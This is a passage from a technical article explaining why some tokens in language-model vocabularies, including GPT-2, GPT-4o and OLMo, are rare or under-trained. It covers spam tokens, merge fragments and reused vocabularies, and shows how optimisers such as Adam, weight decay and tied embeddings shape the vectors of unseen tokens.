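| "UCHIJ" | Minecraft crash logs | 5 |
| "@#&" | Censored swear words | 25 |
| "TextColor" | Program code, including a cheat script | 97 |

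Most of the known glitch tokens had low counts in OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, and most of the rare tokens tested behaved as glitch tokens. This supports one part of the usual explanation, that these strings were scarce in GPT-2's training text, although a count of zero in OpenWebText doesn't prove that GPT-2 never saw the string. The explanation also requires the strings to have been common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but OpenAI has not published that text.

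### Strings from a single source

BPE counts how often a pair occurs but not how many documents contain it, so one long, repetitive file can give a string its own token. The clearest evidence comes from StarCoder2, whose developers published the text they used for its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to a single document that demonstrates the maximum length of a Java variable name by repeating mock Latin. The token " Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a Swiss German dialect, came from one source file that lists Wordle solutions by dialect.

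*From Where Words Come* (2026) measured this more generally for program code. It trained a BPE tokenizer and a model that used it, and counted the repositories (code projects) in which each merge appeared. Some under-trained tokens were among the first 5,000 merges, so the problem is not limited to rare strings at the end of the vocabulary. "FHIR" and "PHPFHIR" occurred in only one PHP project, and "chordie" came from a repository of guitar tools. The number of repositories in which a merge appeared was a better guide to under-training than the number of programming languages.

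A similar case in GPT-2's vocabulary is "ÃÂ", a garbled sequence that often appears when text is decoded with the wrong encoding. BPE repeatedly merged the sequence with itself, so each new token was twice as long as the last. *Glitch token catalog* attributes the longest of them to one website, where a few old comments contain more than 600,000 of these characters.

### Chinese spam in the GPT-4o vocabulary

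OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary, o200k, of about 200,000 tokens. Chinese speakers soon noticed that many of its longer Chinese tokens were advertising phrases for gambling and pornography. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these phrases systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They call a Chinese token polluted if it encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese.

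Adult or gambling content is often not apparent from a token's literal meaning. The token "青青草", for example, means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. Zhang and colleagues therefore had twelve native speakers label the tokens with the help of Google. In unclear cases, they counted a token as adult or gambling content if at least three of the first five search results were of that kind. Of more than 1,600 tokens with three or more Chinese characters, they labelled 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 for gambling and 219 for adult content. The rest of the polluted tokens relate to unofficial game servers or video sites, or are odd phrases such as "leave something for the master".

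They then asked several OpenAI models to repeat polluted and ordinary Chinese tokens.

| Model | Vocabulary | Ordinary tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Older | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | o200k | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | o200k | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | o200k | 96.7% | 51.7% |

GPT-4-turbo's tokenizer splits the same phrases into several smaller tokens, and the model copies all of the phrases, so they are not inherently hard to copy. They are somewhat harder to explain than ordinary tokens. GPT-4-turbo explained 86.1% of ordinary tokens and 72.2% of polluted ones, while GPT-4o explained 88.0% and 43.7%. Some of GPT-4o's drop on polluted tokens must therefore occur because the phrases are obscure.

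These failures do not show whether OpenAI removed the spam before training. In the forum thread *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, one commenter guessed that OpenAI did so after building the vocabulary. He argued that if GPT-4 had trained on so much spam, researchers who tricked it into outputting memorised text would have found more spam. Another commenter pointed out that this research dated from November 2023, before GPT-4o existed, and that the older GPT-4 vocabulary had normal Chinese tokens.

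Zhang and colleagues think that the spam stayed in the pretraining text but was missing from later tuning. They found that a model given one polluted token tends to produce others, as if they had appeared together in its training text. They also found a news page in mC4, a public web collection, that contains the name of one gambling game 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom of the page. But GPT-3 also confused glitch tokens with one another, so poor vectors alone could explain why a model replaces one spam phrase with another. The vectors of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model with the same vocabulary, provide a more direct test.

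To look for polluted tokens elsewhere, the team fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, on 3,920 labelled examples. The detector takes a token and its top ten Google results and assigns the token to a category. The study covers GPT and 23 other models. The detector found 118 polluted tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary, 48 in Qwen's, 19 in GLM4's, 17 in DeepSeek-V3's, 6 in Llama 3's and 1 in Gemma's. Even these small numbers are probably too high, because the tokens flagged for GLM4 include "sexual disease", the video site iQiYi and the popular game Honor of Kings, none of which suggests spam.

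### What a token's number reveals about web pages

Because BPE adds the most frequent pairs first, a low token number suggests a common string. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how much polluted text OpenAI had collected. They trained BPE tokenizers on four public collections, counted the frequency F of each token, and fitted a curve to the relation between F and the token's number i:

F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

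Here a and b are fitted constants, and b is negative because frequency falls as the number rises. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic scales. The points scatter widely around it, so the fit includes a middle line and upper and lower bounds that enclose nearly all of them.

They checked the method in two ways. Bounds from one collection usually contained at least 96% of the frequencies in another, but only 60–69% when the target was Dolma, a collection with a wider spread. They also estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, but the true figure was 2.14%, and their breakdown by kind of spam was even less accurate.

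Their best-known estimate concerns token 185,946, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress. From the curve, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on web pages containing it, which must be about 0.017%, and concluded that related pages made up 0.5% of the data. To test this, they mixed such pages into the Pile, a large public text collection, at 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its real number, and three shorter pieces of the name also received numbers close to their real ones. Higher or lower proportions gave a worse match.

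That is reasonable evidence about the text used to build the vocabulary, provided that the rest of that text resembled the Pile. It is much weaker evidence about the text GPT-4o was trained on. A token's number is fixed before training begins, so it would be the same even if OpenAI had then removed all of these pages from the training data. It is also unclear what the 0.5% is a share of, because the study's introduction describes it as a share of the Chinese training data, but the test adds the pages at 0.5% of a mostly English collection.

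The study also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello" with token number 188,633. The two token numbers differ by only 1.4%, so the curve must give them almost the same frequency. The formula then multiplies frequency by length in bytes, which is 2.5 times greater for the name because it has five characters and the greeting has two. Nearly all of the reported difference therefore appears to come from the length of the strings.

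### Pieces left over from merging

Filtering cannot explain why " practition" was a glitch token in GPT-3, since the word "practitioner" appears in all kinds of text. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* left the token unexplained. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a later forum post, found it in only 13 places in OpenWebText, although " practitioner" was in 9,942 files and " practitioners" in 14,646.

BPE first created " practition" as token 17,629, when it was part of every occurrence of "practitioner" and "practitioners". It then created " practitioners" as token 24,068 and " practitioner" as token 32,110. After that, the tokenizer used the longer tokens wherever it could, and " practition" became a fragment token. It still appears in rare forms such as "practitioning", in words broken across lines and in misspellings.

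The tokenizer splits the misspelling " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", even though " practitioner" and "r" would use a longer piece. This happens because of the order of the merges. The merge that forms "err" is number 8,056, so it happens long before " practition" can combine with "er".

The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain all three tokens, so the fragment is unlikely to have come from a peculiarity of GPT-2's text. Any large body of English would probably produce it.

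*BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives a measure of how far a token exists only inside a longer one. When BPE merges x₁ with x₂, the measure for x₁ is

IoS(x₁) = (frequency of the pair x₁x₂) / (frequency of x₁)

IoS stands for "intersection over self", and a value near 1 means that x₁ almost never occurs without x₂. The paper's example is "entucky", which is nearly always part of "Kentucky". In the toy vocabulary built from "hug", "pug" and similar words, "ug" occurred 20 times just before the third merge, 15 of them after an "h", so its score was 0.75. The 5 occurrences in "pug" kept it in use.

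For Reddit usernames, the gap between a fragment's token number and that of the first longer token built from it is near 1. *A new class of glitch tokens* notes that " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090, which suggests that the shorter string hardly ever appeared without "Fan". The post proposes using such small gaps to find fragments without access to the model. This method would miss " practition", whose first merge into a longer token came 6,439 numbers later. A fragment shared by several words can have a large gap because each merge takes only some of its occurrences, even if the last merge leaves almost none.

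*LiteToken* (2026) calls such tokens "intermediate merge residues" and gives "ruptions", " democr" and "atically" as examples. Fragments are also common in program code. *From Where Words Come* found that "perty", "verride" and "urrent" were under-trained although they occurred in many repositories, presumably inside words such as "property", "override" and "current". Counting the sources that contain each token, which exposed "PHPFHIR", would therefore have missed these fragments.

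The proportion of fragments depends on the algorithm. Unigram, the main alternative to BPE, starts with a large vocabulary and removes the entries that contribute least. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), Bostrom and Durrett found in 2020 that both kinds of vocabulary contain a "dead zone" of rarely used intermediate tokens, but that these tokens make up a larger proportion of BPE vocabularies.

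*MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that were trained on the same text and shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary BPE, merging pieces of words, while the other built tokens out of several words. The model with ordinary BPE had far more tokens whose vectors resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. The comparison relies on vectors alone, but it suggests that late BPE merges add many strings the model seldom sees.

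### Why "ortunately" fails and " volunte" does not

If rarity causes the failures, only the rarest fragments should fail. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* gives counts for four fragments in OpenWebText and names one of the longer tokens that replaced each.

| Fragment | Files | Longer token | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioners" | 14,646 |
| "ortunately" | 14 | "Fortunately" | 15,667 |
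| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteers" | 20,284 |
| " behavi" | 65 | " behavior" | 20,609 |

The token "ortunately" almost never occurs, even though it could follow an "F" in many texts, because "Fortunately", "fortunately" and the version with a leading space are all tokens themselves. The post reports that " practition" and "ortunately" behaved as glitch tokens in GPT-2 while the others mostly did not, and guesses that the threshold was around 15 files.

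Rarity fits the results for these four tokens better than the part of the word each token covers. The part covered could explain why "ortunately" fails and " volunte" does not, since "ortunately" lacks the start of its word and " volunte" is a natural beginning that the model can complete. But " practition" is also the beginning of a word, and it fails. Four tokens are too few to establish a threshold, the tests were informal, and a count of files ignores how often a token occurs in each one.

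The catalogue suggests that OpenAI deleted the rarest fragments, because none seemed to be rarer than these. Standard BPE has no such step, and "EStreamFrame" remained in the vocabulary with a count of zero. A commenter on the thread wondered why " behavio" is not a token when " behavi" is. Deletion is not needed to explain this either, because BPE had already merged "o" and "r" into "or" and could go directly from " behavi" to " behavior".

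Other tokens are much harder to explain by frequency. *Glitch token catalog* finds ".[" in 20,604 of the 20,610 files and "][" in 20,471, mostly in Wikipedia references and code, and both were on the 2023 list of glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins described that list as imperfect and its punctuation tokens as borderline, so these two may be false positives. The longest "ÃÂ" token is a better counterexample. It occurs 9,468 times, far more often than " volunte" probably does, but in only 26 files and always amid the same kind of garbage. The number of different contexts in which a token appears may therefore matter as well as its total count. *Glitch token catalog* also proposes that GPT-2 learns to ignore tokens that don't help it predict what follows.

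### A vocabulary reused on other text

Building a good vocabulary takes work, so many developers adopt an existing one. If their training text differs from the text used to build the vocabulary, some of the inherited tokens will be rare in it. Land and Bartolo's results allow a rough test of this because they include seven models that share two vocabularies. The counts below cover tokens that failed their strict repetition test.

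| Vocabulary | Model | Parameters | Vocabulary made for this model's text | Tied embeddings | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 0.4 billion | Yes | Yes | 49 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | No | No | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 6 billion | No | No | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | Yes | No | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia | 6.7 billion | Yes | No | 14 |
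| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 7 billion | No | No | 178 |

In both groups, the models that borrowed their vocabulary have more confirmed tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in either GPT-2 model, so GPT-2's training text may have contained the name often enough for it to pass the low threshold. OpenAI later reused the same vocabulary for GPT-3, which it trained on a different and much larger collection of text. GPT-3's well-known failure may therefore be due as much to this reuse as to filtering.

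The GPT-2 models are also the only ones in their group that tie their embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to choose the tokens to test differently. The choice of method seems to matter little, since several methods gave between 175 and 179 tokens in OLMo. The models also vary in size, but GPT-NeoX, by far the largest, has the fewest bad tokens.

Two other differences are harder to rule out. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to the weights used in a given step, while OLMo v1.7 also shrinks the vectors of tokens absent from that step, which could make its failures more severe. OLMo's faulty handling of spaces and line breaks may also matter. Land and Bartolo left the tokens it made unreachable out of the 178, but splitting text differently also changes how often other tokens occur.

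Counts can vary widely between models from one developer. Gemma 2B has about four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, although they share a vocabulary. Cohere's Command R has 306, and the larger Command R+ has 75. Given this variation, the threefold difference between GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is easier to attribute to ordinary variation between models. OLMo's count is about 18 times GPT-NeoX's, which is much harder to explain that way. GPT-NeoX also comes closest to a controlled case, because its developers used the Pile for both the tokenizer and the model.

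The GPT-4 vocabulary, cl100k, has spread in the same way. Qwen and Llama 3 extended it, StableLM2 adopted it with small changes, and all three have trouble with " ForCanBeConverted" or a longer form of it. Some tokens that Qwen's developers added are also under-trained, including valid Korean syllables that never occur in normal writing. StableLM2's developers split numbers into single digits, so the inherited multi-digit tokens no longer appeared in training.

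Reuse cannot be the only cause here, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models OpenAI built cl100k for, also fail on many of these strings. *Taxonomy of glitch tokens*, a web page accompanying Li and colleagues' study, reports that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 share 1,827 glitch tokens, an overlap of about 65%. That is nearly twice the overlap between the two Llama 2 chat models.

### Bytes, reserved slots and processing errors

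Some tokens would stay untrained whatever text the developer chose, such as those for the 13 bytes that valid UTF-8 never uses. Two of these, C0 and C1, could only begin two-byte encodings of characters that fit in one byte. The other eleven, F5 to FF, would begin characters beyond the range of Unicode. F1 and F2 are valid but begin only characters that Unicode has not yet assigned, so they are very rare.

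Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have byte tokens for ordinary letters and digits. These are redundant because each character already has its own token, which the tokenizer always uses instead.

Developers also reserve slots for control markers they may need later, so they can fine-tune a model without changing its tokenizer. However, Land and Bartolo found that several markers they had expected to be unused, such as the one for a masked word, had evidently appeared in training. Code repositories and guides to language models mention these markers in plain text, and some tokenizers convert that text into the real control token.

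Errors in preparing text can also put a string in the vocabulary but not in the training data. 01.AI's Yi model has under-trained tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", and Land and Bartolo suspect that the tokenizer's data lost the backslash but kept the letter. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, although both characters are common in computer files. Land and Bartolo take this as a sign that OpenAI cleaned the training text in a way that it does not clean users' prompts. If so, a tab in a prompt would select a token that GPT-2 had never learned.

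## What training does to the vector of a token it never sees

Every token in the vocabulary starts with random input and output embeddings, even if it never appears in the training text. Training barely changes an unseen token's input embedding, but it changes the output embedding at every step. If the model ties its embeddings, the two are a single vector, so updates to the output embedding also change the input embedding.

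### Input embeddings: no occurrence, no gradient

The loss depends on a token's input embedding eⱼ only through the positions where token j occurs. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the vector, by adding up contributions from those positions:

∂L/∂eⱼ = Σ ∂L/∂xᵢ, over all positions i where the input is token j

Here xᵢ is the first value of the residual stream at position i. If token j is absent from the batch (the text processed in one training step), the sum has no terms, so the gradient is zero. In an untied model, the input embedding of a token that never occurs therefore has a zero gradient at every step and keeps its random starting value.

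Weight decay is the one thing that can still change it. The shrinking factor at each step, (1 − ηλ) for learning rate η and decay rate λ, is almost exactly exp(−ηλ) because ηλ is tiny. Over a whole training run the factors combine to

final length ≈ starting length × exp(−λΣη)

where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. With λ = 0.1, a mean learning rate of 0.00015 and 200,000 steps, Ση is 30 and λΣη is 3. The vector ends at exp(−3), or about 5%, of its starting length. Its direction is still the random one it started with.

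The result depends heavily on how long the run is. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) lists full training settings for models of several sizes. These models were trained with weight decay of λ = 0.1, but their embeddings were exempt, so the last column below gives the calculated effect of the same schedules on an unused input vector if decay applied. The learning rate falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak, so it averages about 55% of the peak.

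| Parameters | Training tokens | Steps | Mean learning rate | λΣη | Length left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 51,000 | 0.00033 | 1.68 | 19% |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 203,000 | 0.00033 | 6.71 | 0.1% |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 203,000 | 0.00014 | 2.80 | 6% |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 50,000 | 0.00011 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 200,000 | 0.00011 | 2.20 | 11% |

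After the shorter run of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, an unused vector would still have more than half its starting length. A published decay rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is scaled by the learning rate. Some developers multiply parameters by (1 − λ) at each step, whatever the learning rate. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, used this variant with λ = 0.0001 in runs of 100,000 steps. An unused input vector decayed this way would keep exp(−10), or about 0.005%, of its starting length, even though the stated rate is a thousand times smaller than 0.1.

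Early in training, the input embeddings of tokens that do occur have not moved far either. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each embedding and its starting value in an untied one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After 20,000 steps, the average was 0.87 for input embeddings and 0.56 for output embeddings. They attribute the difference to the output layer's direct connection to the loss. Sparse updates probably contribute too, since the input embeddings of rare tokens receive few gradients but count as much in the average as those of common tokens.

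### Output embeddings: a push at every position

An output embedding takes part in every prediction, whether or not its token is in the text, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. If t is the token that actually comes next, the loss is

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of L with respect to the logit zⱼ is pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Since zⱼ = uⱼ · h, the derivative of zⱼ with respect to the output embedding uⱼ is h, the final state. Multiplying the two gives

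∂L/∂uⱼ = (pⱼ − yⱼ) h

Plain gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient. This moves the correct token's vector towards h by η(1 − pₜ)h and every other token's vector away from h by ηpⱼh.

Consider a toy vocabulary of the three candidates from the earlier softmax example, A, B and C, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. A is always correct, and h stays fixed. At the first step A has a probability of 0.665, so its vector moves by +0.335ηh, while B's moves by −0.245ηh and C's by −0.090ηh. The three moves add up to zero. B and C both move along −h, even if their vectors started in quite different directions.

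Each move is a multiple of h, and it changes the token's logit by that multiple times the squared length of h. If η times this squared length is 1, each step lowers the logits of B and C by their respective probabilities.

| Steps completed | Logits of A, B and C | Next push on B | Next push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.33, 0.76, −0.09 | 0.159 | 0.068 |
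| 5 | 2.98, 0.31, −0.30 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 3.37, 0.07, −0.44 | 0.035 | 0.021 |

Training pushes the unseen token's logit down less strongly as the token's probability falls, but the push never reaches zero. Once the probability is small and the other logits are stable, each further drop of 1 in the token's logit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous one.

### Why unused output vectors share a direction

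In a real model h varies with the context, and the push on a never-correct token is the average of −pⱼh over all positions. Suppose two equally common contexts have final states (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the token has the same probability p in both. The pushes −p(3, 1) and −p(3, −1) average to −p(3, 0) because the second components cancel. This average points directly away from the average final state, (3, 0). If the token is more probable in one context, the push from that context is larger and lowers the token's probability faster there, which tends to even out the difference.

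Every token that is never the correct prediction receives this same kind of push, added to its own random starting vector. Random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so if the starting vectors have length r and the accumulated push has length s, two such tokens have a cosine similarity of roughly s²/(r² + s²). That is 0.5 when the push is as long as the starting vector, and 0.9 when it is three times as long.

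In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019), Gao, He and colleagues proved a stronger result about a word that never appears. They hold all other parameters fixed and look for the output vector that minimises the loss. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every final state, the best vector is infinitely long, because moving further along v always lowers the word's logit in every context. In the two-context example, (−1, 0) is such a direction, since its dot product with each final state is −3. Gao and colleagues show that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the final states (the set of all their weighted averages) does not contain the origin. They argue that layer normalisation makes this condition very likely in practice. The vector stays finite in a real training run, but when such a direction exists,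 the loss itself does not limit the vector's length.

The final state adapts as well. Its gradient is

∂L/∂h = Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ − uₜ

so each update moves h towards the correct token's vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the vectors. When thousands of unused vectors share a direction, the network can lower all their logits at once by giving every final state a constant component that opposes it. Land and Bartolo suggest this reading of the shared direction, and describe their account of the training dynamics as a working hypothesis.

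"Low" here means low relative to the other logits. If every output embedding shifts by the same vector c, every logit changes by c · h and the probabilities stay the same. Stollenwerk and colleagues use this fact to stabilise training without changing any predictions, by subtracting the mean output embedding after each step.

Some developers add other measures against extreme logits. The most common, z-loss, penalises the square of log Σ exp(zₖ). An unused token contributes almost nothing to that sum, so z-loss doesn't stop its logit from falling further. Gemma 2 instead passes its logits through a function that keeps them between −30 and 30. As an unused token's logit approaches −30, the gradient pushing it down shrinks because the function is almost flat there.

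### How Adam enlarges the small pushes

The toy calculation used plain gradient descent, whose steps are proportional to the gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. For every parameter it keeps two running averages, m of the gradient g and v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

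parameter ← parameter − η · m / (√v + ε)

Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only in the first steps. If a gradient g stays constant, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so each step moves the parameter by about η, however small g is.

The gradient of an unused output embedding, the average of pⱼh, is tiny but points in the same direction at every step, so Adam turns it into steps of nearly full size. The token's logit therefore falls at a steady rate, whereas under plain gradient descent its fall would slow down. The steps shrink only when the gradient's size approaches ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and an average final state whose components are around 1, the step drops to half its full size when the token's probability is about 10⁻⁸.

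Adam also moves the mean of the output embeddings. In the toy vocabulary, the plain gradient descent moves of 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090 sum to zero, so the mean of the three vectors does not change. Under Adam, the three moves are equal in size, but A moves towards h while B and C move away from it, so the mean also moves away from h. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk prove this in general. Because the probabilities sum to one, the gradients of all output embeddings sum to zero at every position, so plain gradient descent never moves the mean. Adam does, because it scales the gradients of different tokens by different amounts.

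They also found that v was roughly proportional to a token's share of the text during training, with an average R² of 0.85 (a perfect linear fit would give 1). The step size is proportional to 1/√v, so a token 10,000 times rarer than another has an effective learning rate about 100 times higher. The proportionality between v and frequency can't hold exactly for a token that never occurs, since it would make v zero. That token's v comes entirely from the small probabilities the model assigns to it by mistake.

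Earlier research had found the shift but had not explained it this way. Gao and colleagues observed that the word vectors of a translation model lay in a narrow cone, with positive cosine similarity between almost all pairs. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Biś, Podkorytov and Liu showed in *Too Much in Common* (2021) that the vectors form a cone mostly because they have all shifted in the same direction, and that they spread almost evenly around their shared centre. Biś and colleagues attributed the shift to the "common enemy effect", in which every context pushes all the wrong tokens the same way. Yu and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gradients of rare tokens cause the cone. Both explanations depend on the scaling in Adam, because without it the pushes on the wrong tokens would exactly balance the pull on the right one and the centre would not move.

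To test the explanation, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk built a variant called Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's v with the average over the vocabulary. They trained models of 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeating each combination three times with each optimiser. All the models had tied embeddings, which were trained without weight decay. They also tried plain gradient descent with momentum on the smallest model's embeddings. The results for 125 million parameters and 20 billion tokens were as follows.

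| Optimiser for the embeddings | Length of the mean vector | Mean vector's length relative to an average token's | Correlation of length with frequency | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2.14 | 0.82 | −0.66 | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.11 | 0.03 | +0.77 | 2.97 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.76 | 3.00 |

The displacement almost vanishes when all tokens share one v, both here and in every other small-scale setting. This is strong evidence that Adam's per-token scaling causes most of the displacement. In larger models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained once per setting, Coupled Adam reduced the displacement but did not remove it. At 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, the mean vector's length was 0.96 with Adam and 0.49 with Coupled Adam. They suspect that tying causes the rest but did not test this. Coupled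 Adam's loss was slightly worse than Adam's in the shorter of these large runs and marginally better in the longer ones.

The correlation column is harder to apply to rare tokens because a few very common tokens dominate a correlation with raw frequency. With standard Adam, frequent tokens had shorter vectors than rare ones, which seems to contradict the idea that short vectors indicate little training. Lopardo and colleagues plotted vector length against frequency for a tied OLMo model and found that length rose up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. Both results could be true of the same model if the rarest tokens have short vectors, moderately common ones have long vectors, and the most common ones have shorter vectors again.

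These experiments included unused tokens but did not measure them separately. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report that the lowest token frequency in their data was zero, and their models had 50,304 rows for the 50,257 entries of the GPT-2 vocabulary. The 47 extra rows can never be a correct answer, so comparing them under the three optimisers would directly test what Adam does to a token that never appears in training.

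### Tied embeddings: the output side sets the input vector

In a tied model, one vector receives the gradients of both roles:

gradient for token j = Σ ∂L/∂xᵢ over its occurrences + the average of (pⱼ − yⱼ)h over all positions

For a token that never occurs, the first sum is empty and yⱼ is always 0, so only the average of pⱼh remains, which pushes the token's vector away from the final states. When a user's prompt later contains the token, a tied model receives a vector that training shaped only to keep the token from being predicted. Two unused tokens enter a tied model as near copies of each other, whereas they enter an untied model as different random vectors, possibly very short ones.

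Lopardo and colleagues provide evidence that the output role generally shapes tied tables more than the input role does. They took a tied model and a similar untied one, fitted a linear map from one table to another, and measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of matching tokens.

| Pair of models | Untied output to tied | Untied input to tied | Untied input to untied output |
|---|---|---|---|
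| OLMo-1B, two versions | 0.719 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.637 | 0.507 | 0.518 |

Tied tables resemble output tables more than input tables. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their data, which could account for some of the dissimilarity, but GPT-Neo and Pythia were both trained on the Pile and show the same pattern. Lopardo and colleagues found that gradients from the output side dominate updates to the shared table early in training, and that scaling up the input gradients reduces the bias toward the output side. The scaling result is better evidence of cause because scaling changes only the balance between the two roles. The similarity figures are averages over tokens that mostly do occur in training, whereas for an unused token the output side supplies the entire gradient.

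The common displacement may also explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found many of GPT-2's glitch tokens near the centre of the full set of vectors. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's small tied model, the mean vector was 82% as long as an average token's vector, so most of each vector was the part that all tokens share. A token whose vector contained little beyond this shared part would lie near the centre. GPT-J is untied, and the explanation there could be simpler if its glitch tokens' input vectors stayed short while other tokens' vectors grew in all directions.

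Tying is now used mostly in smaller models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied, and those with 8 billion or more are untied. The same unused token can therefore have nearly the same vector as other unused tokens in a small Qwen3 model, but its own random vector in a large one.

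### Which predictions depend on weight decay

The loss gives unused output vectors their shared direction regardless of weight decay, but the length of an unused input vector in an untied model depends entirely on weight decay. Land and Bartolo found a third practice in OLMo v1, in addition to those of OLMo v1.7 and GPT-NeoX described earlier.

| Practice | Model | Unused input vector, if untied | Unused output vector |
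|---|---|---|---|
| Decay on all embeddings | OLMo v1.7 | Shrinks towards zero | Shared direction, limited length |
| Decay only on weights used in the step | GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Keeps its starting length | Shared direction, limited length |
| No decay on embeddings | OLMo v1 | Keeps its starting length | Shared direction, no limit from decay |

Under the second practice, unused input vectors don't decay because the network never looks them up, but every output vector is used in every step, so it still decays. Decay cannot erase the shared direction from the output vectors, because as a vector shrinks, the token's probability rises and the push along that direction grows until it balances the decay.

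Land and Bartolo's measurements agree with the input column. They report that the input vectors of untrained tokens have lengths near zero in OLMo v1.7 but not in GPT-NeoX, Pythia or OLMo v1. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia these vectors are still shorter than most, presumably because the vectors of common tokens grow during training. The models also differ in ways other than weight decay, and Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic experiment on recent models that varied only the decay.

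### Rare tokens and tokens with a single context

When a token occurs only a few times, Adam changes its vector by an amount that hardly depends on the size of each gradient. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the values Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used, one isolated occurrence moves each number in an untied input vector by about 5.8η in total, spread over the following steps, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00015, this comes to about 0.0009. If the starting values are around 0.02, a common choice, at least 23 occurrences would have to change a number in the same direction to move it by 0.02.

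Weight decay also shrinks what a token's vector has gained from training. In the worked case with λΣη = 3, an occurrence halfway through training keeps only exp(−1.5), or 22%, of its effect by the end. For a token that occurs once every k steps, gain and decay balance when each number in its vector is at most about 5.8/(λk). With λ = 0.1, that is 0.058 for a token seen every 1,000 steps and 0.0058 for one seen every 10,000. Vector length should therefore rise gradually with frequency among rare tokens, with no sharp line between trained and untrained ones. In OLMo v1.7, input vector length did follow training counts across the whole frequency range.

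On the output side, a rare token's vector moves towards h on the few occasions when the token is correct and away from h the rest of the time. Gao and colleagues proved that if the share ε of sentences containing a word is small enough, its best vector lies close to the one it would have if it never appeared. The squared distance between the two is at most

4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

Here B and β limit the size and the downward curvature of the loss on sentences with the word, and α is the minimum curvature of the loss on sentences without it. The bound is weaker than it looks for very rare words, because the curvature on sentences without the word is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the word's probability. This approaches zero as p falls, so α has to come mostly from regularisation such as weight decay.

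Appearing often in the training data does not guarantee a token a good vector. GPT-2's longest "ÃÂ" token is frequent but appears only in one kind of garbled text. Its output vector can learn to point towards the model's final hidden states in that context, but once the model predicts the token there with probability p close to 1, the pull towards those states, which is proportional to 1 − p, nearly stops. Its input vector learns only from errors in predicting later tokens, and these errors are tiny if the surrounding text already makes those tokens obvious. Adam can enlarge the resulting updates, but they still reflect only that context and do not prepare the vector for a request to repeat the string.

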